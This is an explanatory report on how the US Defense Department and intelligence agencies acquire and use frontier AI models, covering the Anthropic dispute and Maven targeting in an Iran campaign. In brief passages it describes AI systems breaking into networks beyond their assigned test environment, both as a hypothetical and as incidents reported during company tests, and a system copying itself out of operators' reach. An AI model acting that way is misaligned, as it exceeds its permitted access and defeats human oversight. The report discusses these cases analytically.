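# Advanced AI as a source of military and intelligence advantage, and the risks of seeking dominance through it

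## The terms, the agencies and the state of the technology

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, translate intercepted messages, pick out targets, write software and look for weak points in computer networks. Older military AI consisted mostly of narrow tools, each good for one job. Since the early 2020s interest has moved to general-purpose models, which private companies train on huge amounts of text, images and computer code and sell to both civilians and governments. Many defence officials expect these models to give their side an edge in particular tasks, and some expect a lead so large that no rival could catch up.

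US officials now express hopes of that size. When the Pentagon renamed its AI office in November 2026, the office's head, Cameron Stanley, described the goal as "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and security, in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack on the United States.

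### What the words mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but would not count today. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A single AGI system could do the work of both an intelligence analyst and a budget officer without being rebuilt. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. A hypothetical example is a system that plans military campaigns better than any general staff and also designs weapons better than any laboratory. These thresholds are loose. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, for instance, reserves "superintelligence" for machines that surpass people in every single domain, a stricter requirement than "nearly every".

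An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers and users intend, which is a separate question from how capable it is. For example, a model instructed to find flaws in one test network is aligned in that respect if it stays inside that network, but not if it breaks into another company's servers because the answers are there. Operators may still be able to switch off a misaligned system. Loss of control is the worse situation in which people can no longer correct or stop the system, for example because it has copied itself to machines they cannot find.

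The remaining terms come from the study of strategy. Dominance means lasting superiority that rivals cannot offset. An air force whose software finds targets faster has only an edge in one task, and may lose it once the other side buys similar software or learns to hide better. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. A state would have one if it could disarm every rival overnight without serious harm to itself. The main obstacle to such an advantage is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Missile submarines on patrol are the standard example, because they could still retaliate after an attacker had destroyed every silo and airfield on land.

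In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe and respond in kind, which can leave them all less safe. For example, a country may build missile defences, and its neighbour may build more missiles because it fears the defences are cover for a first strike. A preventive attack is one made now because the attacker expects the rival to be stronger later; Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a common example. Misperception occurs when leaders are mistaken about capabilities or intentions. In 2003, for example, American and British leaders believed that Iraq held stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found none after the invasion.

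### A new official name for AI

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The new official term is easy to confuse with "superintelligence". The order covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but leaves existing regulations and contracts unchanged. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text and attributes the change to public hostility towards AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump also objected to the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound unreal. According to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization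 linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, his staff also suggested that the new term would keep the government committed to accelerating AI against America's adversaries.

The order's opening section praises the powers of today's frontier systems, but its definition of "super intelligence" doesn't depend on them. In the third section, Trump gave the term the meaning that Congress had already given "artificial intelligence" in a 2021 law. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 9401*, the term covers any machine-based system that, in pursuit of goals set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a physical or virtual environment. Congress set no minimum level of capability, so a program that predicts when a truck's brakes will wear out meets the definition as fully as the best frontier model does.

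Military practice since then supports this. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, the Marine Corps told its personnel in October that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one and changes no rule on security, privacy, purchasing or responsible use. The article also reports that the Navy is asking for "Super Intelligence" concepts to help lay out the equipment inside a future attack submarine. That may be a sensible use of software, but it has little to do with a machine that surpasses humanity.

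The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a fuller definition that reflects the capabilities praised in the order's opening section. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that only Congress can change the statutory definition and that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be made public. Trump's public statements have gone well beyond the order. In October he posted that the White House regards people who keep using the old term as "THE ENEMY", and in late November, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*, he claimed that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make "Super Intelligence" mandatory, without explaining for whom.

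The official name matters mainly because the phrase was already a technical term, as Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, noted before Trump signed the order. Some of the experts in Terrill (2026), *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, call the official usage more aspirational than accurate. Confusion has already appeared abroad. In the headline of UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*, the two official words become the single technical one, although the article explains that superintelligent systems do not exist. A careful reader can tell the difference, but a foreign intelligence analyst who finds "sovereign Super Intelligence" in a Pentagon statement about military superiority may not dismiss the phrase as branding. In what follows, the official label always appears in quotation marks, and superintelligence without them means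 the actual technology, which is so far hypothetical.

### Who does what

The Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since 2025, began to treat AI as a route to advantage in 2014, when Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced what became the Third Offset Strategy. An offset is a technical answer to an opponent's numbers or growing strength. Earlier offsets were nuclear weapons, used to counter the Soviet army in the 1950s, and precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. Deputy Secretary Robert Work, who led the third attempt, focused on autonomous machines and teams that combined machines with people. In April 2017 he set up Project Maven, a small team whose software was meant to identify objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google supplied some of that software until its employees protested and the company let the contract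 lapse. The department opened a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 and later folded it into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which The Vanguard USA says was founded in December 2021. Meanwhile, Maven grew into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that Vincent describes as the Pentagon's flagship AI software for command and control, battlefield awareness and the merging of intelligence.

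On 13 November 2026 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Its job is to supply the forces with AI tools quickly and in large numbers, under an AI strategy that the department adopted in January 2026. Besides Maven, it manages the War Data Platform, the department's central data hub, and GenAI.mil, which gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Stanley, who took over the office in January, once ran Project Maven and returned to the Pentagon from Amazon Web Services; he reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The department promised that programmes and contracts would continue without interruption. Vincent found that the office's new website names only two officials, fewer than earlier versions did, and Pentagon spokespeople would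 not confirm who was in charge of Maven. This makes it harder for outsiders, including members of Congress, to judge whether the office's tools work as well as it claims.

Three intelligence agencies matter most here. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits foreign sources, carries out covert operations and writes analysis for the president, so it is interested in AI largely as a way to process more documents than its officers can read. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and could use models that translate speech or find flaws in software. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) studies satellite and aerial images and makes maps. In 2023 it took over the part of Project Maven that detects objects in imagery. The NSA and the NGA belong to both the Department of Defense and the intelligence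 community, which is one reason military and intelligence uses of AI are hard to separate.

The Director of National Intelligence heads that community, coordinates its agencies and advises the president. Clayton has held the post since August 2026, after a career in corporate law and financial regulation. In October Trump also put him in charge of a new task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". Its members include Michael from the Pentagon, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). It is a coordinating body and builds no AI itself. Trump asked it to make sure the United States keeps its lead, and to report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027,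 on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. These two tasks may conflict, which could affect how the report treats the risks. Financial Express sees Clayton's appointment as giving the whole of AI policy a strong national-security focus.

### What the models can do in late 2026

Frontier models write and repair software, translate, summarise long files, interpret images and carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with little help. They are also good enough at hacking that the voluntary accord six technology companies signed at the White House in September includes controls against models breaking into systems on their own, according to Arnold & Porter. The most consequential use may be AI research itself. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code the company merged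 in May, though this is the company's own count and code is only one part of research. In an outside test, Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Claude agents worked on the questions of two unpublished papers. They managed all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Experts disagree widely about what comes next. Some believe that AI is speeding up research enough to start a runaway loop and that superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) put even AGI, on a demanding definition, at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Forecasters have often underestimated AI in recent years, which is a reason to distrust the later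 date but does not prove the earlier one, so defence ministries have to plan for both.

### From a model to dominance

A good model can make a country dominant only if several other things also go right, and the case for racing depends on all of them.

A government first has to obtain frontier models, which in the United States means buying them from companies that may attach conditions, and make them work on classified networks with classified data. The models then have to change the outcome of a conflict or a spying operation, beyond saving staff time. They also have to outperform the rival's models, and a rival's progress is hard to measure from outside. Turning even a real lead in AI into military power also takes factories, weapons and trained people, and that power would give dominance only if it could overcome or get around the nuclear forces that protect the strongest rivals. Throughout,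 the government has to keep control of systems it is fielding in a hurry.

Leaders have to judge each of these steps with poor information, and the central dispute is whether a race makes their judgement worse. If they believe that the winner will take everything and that a rival is close behind, they may overestimate what AI can do or accept systems that nobody has tested properly. A government that instead dismisses AI as hype could leave its networks vulnerable, let its forces fall behind, and discover the mistake only in a crisis. Rivals do not wait for the outcome. They can copy or steal the models, sabotage the data centres, hide and multiply their nuclear weapons, offer to negotiate, or attack before the gap widens, and they will choose based on what they believe about the leading country's AI, whether or not they are right.

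## How the US Department of Defense buys and deploys frontier models

Paying customers can often use a new frontier model the day it is released, but a military analyst who works with secret files has to wait while the model passes through several stages. The Department of Defense first signs a contract that sets the price and the permitted uses. The developer or a cloud company then installs a copy on servers that meet the department's security rules, and a senior official formally accepts the risk of running the software on that network by signing an authorisation to operate. Testers should also check that the model does its job and fails in ways its users can handle. Analysts then get access, but much of the process starts again when the developer releases a better version a few months later.

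The department classifies its networks by how sensitive their data is. Impact Level 5 is for information that is unclassified but not public, such as staff records or supply plans. Level 6 is for secret information, and the department uses Level 7 for networks with still more sensitive material. Approval at one level does not carry over to the next, so the department can give millions of staff a chatbot for paperwork and still have no version approved for planning an operation.

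### The January 2026 memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to shorten this route with a six-page strategy memorandum, which the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He argues that AI will redefine military affairs within a decade and that the contest over it is already a race. The United States has advantages in computing power, models, start-up companies and capital, and it has data from two decades of military and intelligence operations that Hegseth says no other military can replicate. Soldiers benefit from these advantages only if they can use them. Private laboratories keep releasing better models, so a force that takes a year to approve each one will always fight with old ones. This argument for faster approval is strong where the newest models are better at the task. For example, a team that defends a network with last year's model may miss flaws that an attacker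 can find with this year's.

Hegseth chose seven "pace-setting projects" to show how fast the department could move.

| Project | Area | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Pair elite combat units with technology companies to find and test ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for managing battles, from campaign planning to strikes |
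| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Speed up simulations, to stay ahead of opponents who use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace a fixed deterrent posture with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Give commercial models to three million staff, at all classification levels |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | Work out a quick and secure way to build agents for office work |

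Each project has a single leader, who reports progress every month. The units meant to use the results had to give a first demonstration by early July. Some aims are much easier to check than others. Logins to GenAI.mil are easy to count, but it is hard to know what success would mean for Project Grant. A target of hours may be realistic for software, such as a new jamming pattern, but it is impossible for a weapon that a factory has to build.

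The memorandum also sets general rules that apply beyond its projects. The department must put new models into service within 30 days of their public release, and a supplier's ability to keep that pace becomes a main criterion in future purchases. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the under secretary for research and engineering, can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth also told the AI office to measure each project's deployment speed, usage and effect on military missions. Usage and mission impact will largely decide which tools keep their funding, and commanders who run exercises without meaningful AI face a budget review. The department had 180 days, until early July, to include a standard clause allowing "any lawful use" in its contracts for AI services. The law firm Holland & Knight expects this clause to conflict with the safety limits that developers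 write into their ordinary terms (*Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026).

Hegseth justified the hurry by arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. He may have meant the technical term, in which case he is accepting systems that may not do what commanders want. But the sentence comes from a passage about speed and adoption rates, and officials also use "alignment" to mean agreement between offices, in which case he is accepting some untidy coordination. The public text of the memorandum contains no estimate of either risk. Hegseth applied the comparison both to tools that draft supply requests and to agents that help plan strikes. It is plausible for the tools, whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct, but much less obvious for the agents.

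### What changed from the Biden years

Under President Joe Biden, the department's 2023 strategy for data, analytics and AI had already called for rapid adoption of commercial technology. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) finds much in common between that strategy and the new one. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum ordering defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster, partly because he feared losing ground to rivals. Officials of both parties have therefore accepted the premise that the US is in a race with rivals.

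The main change is in how the department treats safeguards. The 2023 strategy drew its priorities as a pyramid, with good data at the bottom and responsible AI at the top. Biden's 2024 memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses, such as removing human control from a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments for others. His officials argued that clear limits would speed adoption because commanders would trust the tools more. Hegseth's memorandum omits the department's ethical principles for AI and dismisses earlier ideas of responsible AI as "utopian idealism". It is also more specific than the 2023 strategy about who must do what and by when.

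Hegseth did not repeal the older rules on autonomous weapons, but Defense One warns that commanders may now interpret the required degree of human control differently, or ignore it. The department's directive on these weapons was already loose. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and leaves much to the officer in charge.

### What the laboratories agreed to

In July 2025 the department's AI office, then called the CDAO, made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to build prototypes of AI agents for combat, intelligence and administration. The full $800 million would be less than a thousandth of a defence budget of nearly a trillion dollars. But the agreements also made the companies advisers, so they have more influence than the sum suggests.

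The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Under all four agreements, the department can share its plans, threat briefings and test data with the companies. In return, the companies comment on its AI strategy, take part in war games, and forecast the progress of frontier models and the risks of future ones. The stated purpose of the risk forecasts is to avoid "strategic surprise". Google also agreed to brief the department on how adversaries use AI.

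This arrangement could improve or distort the department's judgement. The laboratories know more about their unreleased models than any official does, so ignoring them would make the department more likely to underestimate what is coming. But they also sell the models, and they gain if the department believes that the next one will be decisive. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that company forecasts have come with little evidence and focused on risks that help the companies, such as an AI arms race. She wants independent assessments instead.

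OpenAI amended its agreement on 27 February 2026 to cover classified networks. The amendment lets the company place engineers with military staff, including at the commands that run operations. The government blacked out an entire section on "system oversight". The released documents on Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government has not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may include one.

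Another document from the lawsuit describes models with "minimal refusal rates" for military work. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* reports that OpenAI told reporters the document was a department draft whose wording the company had rejected, and that a department official said no active contract contains the wording. A Pentagon lawyer had initially confirmed the document but later withdrew the confirmation. The document is therefore better evidence that the department asked for such models than that it received them.

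On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with seven companies for its networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) lists them as SpaceX (which had taken over xAI and its Grok models), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The department soon added Oracle. Emil Michael, the under secretary, said the aim was "absolute decision superiority", which means making better and faster decisions than any opponent.

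The armed forces could use fewer frontier models that spring than the number of suppliers suggests. Reflection had not yet released a model, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, and an official told the Los Angeles Times that some of the eight companies still had no formal contract (*Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*, 2026).

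### GenAI.mil in use

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the department added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok, both for unclassified work at Impact Level 5. By then it had counted 1.7 million users among its more than three million staff, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* (2026). Just over three weeks later, its top AI officer reported more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). If both counts are right, at least 300,000 people used the platform for the first time in September. The same officer rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament".

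The numbers show that the department can put a commercial tool in front of most of its workforce within a year, but not what people gained from it. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that subordinates may not bring in any product they have not run through AI at least once. The official sensibly wants people to learn a new skill, but such an order also raises usage whether or not the products get better, and usage is one of the measures that decide funding under Hegseth's memorandum.

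A second official warned Vincent not to "oversell where we are". This official pays for Anthropic's Claude at home and estimated that 20 minutes with it produces as much as four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official could not connect other software to the models, build agents or use AI inside an email inbox. Access seems to vary, since in July the platform's staff were teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents. One person's estimate is weak evidence of a twelvefold gap, but it illustrates how a country can have the best models without having the best-equipped military users.

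The platform also gives some idea of how realistic the 30-day rule is. Hegseth announced on 12 January that Grok was coming to the department's networks, and OpenAI announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil. Both arrived on the platform on 31 August, more than seven months after the first announcement and nearly seven months after the second. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, called the addition "long-anticipated". The delays suggest that approval and installation were still slow months after Hegseth demanded speed. They do not prove a breach of the rule, because the 30 days run from a model's public release and a first installation takes more work than an update.

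### The dispute with Anthropic

Before 2026 the department relied heavily on Claude for classified work. Michael has said it depended on Claude alone, while TechSpot describes Claude as one of a few models, mostly available through Palantir's Maven platform. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaders worried the military might use the models where they were unreliable or could cost lives. The department insisted that the contract allow all lawful uses. Its officials accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military decisions and argued that Congress, the courts and the chain of command should set the limits on force.

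Talks broke down in late February. On 27 February, Hegseth announced that he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never put on an American company. He made the formal finding on 3 March. One of the two laws he used, in Title 10 of the US Code, concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. Anthropic challenged both decisions in court.

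The courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on the Title 10 designation and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. The judge found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. The majority held that the 2018 law requires no malicious intent and that Hegseth had acted because contract talks failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements. It also excused him for skipping a required procedure, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

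Evidence about reliability persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The department argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate mid-operation, and the judges found this concern reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This is the department's best argument, because a commander who plans around a tool needs to know in advance what it will do, and an unexpected refusal can be as dangerous as a wrong answer. Anthropic's supporters reply that the company had fixed the refusals and that the department continued to use Claude after calling it a danger.

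The ruling may affect other developers. The majority found a risk in the way Anthropic had trained its model, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the model after installation. Every developer trains its models, and most train them to refuse some requests. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the full court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that companies will avoid building safeguards if any limit the department dislikes can lead to a blacklisting. They also pointed out that the department is still interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. By excluding Anthropic, the department may lose one of the newest models that Hegseth told it to obtain.

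The department has accepted some limits from other companies. OpenAI says its contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two of these limits closely resemble those Anthropic wanted. OpenAI's clauses may only repeat what law and policy already forbid, which would fit the "any lawful use" rule, but outsiders cannot tell without the full contract. Michael told CNBC in May that guardrails are "negotiable" with every company. This suggests that the quarrel with Anthropic was largely about who decides disputed cases.

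Michael told reporters that by 10 September the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work away from Anthropic and expected to finish that month. He also said that the leading model changes every few months, so a department that can use only one supplier may end up with an inferior model, a risk that exists whoever wins in court. Michael said troops preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, though he has an interest in the change going well.

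On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the 2018 law still allows the department to keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts. Contractors have to remove them only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

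### Who tests the models

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's sponsors would judge whether it works in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require. The cut came before he told the department to adopt new models within a month.

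The January memorandum puts further pressure on testing. Hegseth calls for the removal of "blockers" and lists test and evaluation in the same sentence, alongside authorisations, contracting and hiring. The sentence also mentions "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation", which suggests that he counts some tests as obstacles, though he could mean obstacles that slow testers down. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive tests required by statute, but the main testing laws cover large weapons programmes, which go through trials before full production. Those laws are a poor fit for a chatbot that the department rents and updates every few months, and most of the rules that apply to it are probably internal policies that the board can waive.

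In thirty days, testers can do some useful checks, such as running a model through thousands of prepared questions and trying to trick it into leaking data. They cannot find out how analysts will behave after relying on it for half a year, or how an agent will act in a rare emergency. Hegseth's answer is to test in the field, with user feedback within days and quick corrections. This works for faults that users notice. Users may not complain about an intelligence summary that is plausible but wrong, and the next version may introduce different errors before anyone has found the old ones.

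Trump's order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing of new models by the NSA, and the laboratories run their own evaluations. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the break-ins cast doubt on the companies' fitness to design the safeguards. They also show why testing is worth the delay, since the companies discovered the problem during evaluations rather than during a military operation.

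In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress ordered the department to create a common framework for assessing its AI models. It also required a steering committee of senior officials to study how AI might develop into AGI, what rivals are doing and how the department should govern such systems. Hegseth signed his memorandum about three weeks after the act became law, and its public text does not mention AGI. The committee's report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027, within days of the deadline for the Clayton task force's report to the president.

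## What armed forces and intelligence agencies use the models for

Military and intelligence staff use frontier models mainly to plan strikes, analyse intelligence, and attack or defend computer networks. Officials usually describe the benefit as speed, and nearly all the published figures measure time. Speed is valuable, but a planning team that finishes a strike list in an hour instead of a day has done the task better only if the list also contains better targets or fewer mistakes. It has helped to win a battle only if the strikes leave the enemy less able to fight.

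### Targeting and planning

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data that used to sit in separate computer systems. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which CSIS, a Washington think tank, compiled partly from unpublished Palantir documents. In 2024 US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American forces in the Middle East, used a version that drew on 179 data sources. Such sources can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, search the video and satellite feeds and draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label.

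Once a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel needed, then order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, said in March 2026 that staff used to do this across eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

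The best public measurement comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. Even if the comparison is rough, this is a huge saving in labour. But an exercise cannot fully reproduce an enemy who moves, jams sensors and sets out decoys, and the quoted result does not cover how often the team was wrong.

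Language models, added later, let users question the system in plain English, summarise uploaded documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. An anonymous NGA official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the estimate without describing any test behind it.

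People still make decisions at several points. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) sets out the usual sequence:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places, such as schools, that nobody may strike.
3. A weapons specialist matches targets with munitions.
4. A lawyer explains the legal consequences.
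5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff write the orders for the units.

Department policy requires a person to select every target. Maven shortens some targeting steps, and the next generation of tools may shorten them further. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool built on AI agents. The speed in the title is a goal, and concerns about governing such agents persist.

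### Operation Epic Fury

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began striking Iran in a campaign the US military called Operation Epic Fury. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said they had relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. Anthropic's Claude was the language model inside Maven at the time.

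Accounts differ on how much Claude did. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising a Washington Post report, writes that Maven and Claude together suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. One source said the pairing had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. Defense One argues that Claude mainly helped staff work with Maven's other parts and did not itself recommend targets. It notes that Maven could combine data and assess bomb damage before it had any language model. The accounts could both be right, because Hvylya describes what the whole system produced, while Defense One describes Claude's role within it. There is good evidence that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven in planning the strikes, but nobody has shown publicly how many targets Claude proposed, or how many of those planners would have missed without it.

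Official figures show the pace more clearly. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* covers the first ten days, and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) runs to 28 March. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) gives the Pentagon's total for 38 days.

| Period | Reported total | Average per day since the previous figure |
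| --- | --- | --- |
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 targets | About 1,000 |
| First 10 days | Over 5,000 targets | About 440 |
| First 29 days | Over 11,000 targets | About 320 |
| First 38 days | 13,000 strikes | Not comparable, because one target can take several strikes |

Analysts disagree about how exceptional the first day was. CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither comparison isolates AI's contribution. CENTCOM had assembled what it called the region's largest concentration of American firepower in a generation, and more aircraft and missiles would have allowed more strikes regardless of the planning software.

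The pace also fell by more than half after the first day, though the software presumably worked as well as before. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war, and after that the pace may have depended more on the supply of aircraft, munitions and worthwhile targets. According to Manson's book, as reported by Kane and Chaudhry, Maven has raised the pace of targeting to as many as 5,000 targets in a day. If so, the system can process at least ten times as many targets as US forces were hitting by late March, and making it faster would add few strikes.

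The worst known error happened on the first day, when a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab. Defense One puts the death toll at 175, and Klare writes that most of the victims were students. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that an investigation had found the United States responsible. According to the preliminary findings, the building had once belonged to the military base next door but was fenced off from it between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, so the school stayed in the data as a military target.

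Defense One concludes that the targeting process ran faster than people could check it. That is plausible, since 1,000 targets in a day is one every minute and a half. But the reported findings show that the data was out of date, not that staff lacked time to check it. Planners made a similar mistake without AI in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of faulty maps and databases. Fast targeting can let more of these errors lead to strikes before anyone looks at a recent photograph, though it doesn't create them.

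We also can't judge from one terrible mistake whether Maven made targeting more or less accurate overall. An outsider would need to know how many of the 11,000 targets were wrong or worthless, and how this compares with earlier campaigns. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but gives no combat error rates to support this.

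It is harder still to show that the software affected the outcome of the war. CENTCOM reported more than 150 Iranian vessels damaged or destroyed, a real military result, though again one that depended on ships, aircraft and missiles as well as software. Shashank Joshi of The Economist, quoted by Defense One, saw "operational excellence" in the campaign but no causal mechanism connecting the targets with the aims of the war. Iran was still fighting weeks after the first thousand strikes. Sellers of the technology make much stronger claims for it. Al-Monitor reports that a speaker at a Palantir event claimed that cutting the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

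### Intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies collect far more material than their staff can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Even a mediocre model is useful, because otherwise nobody would see most of the material.

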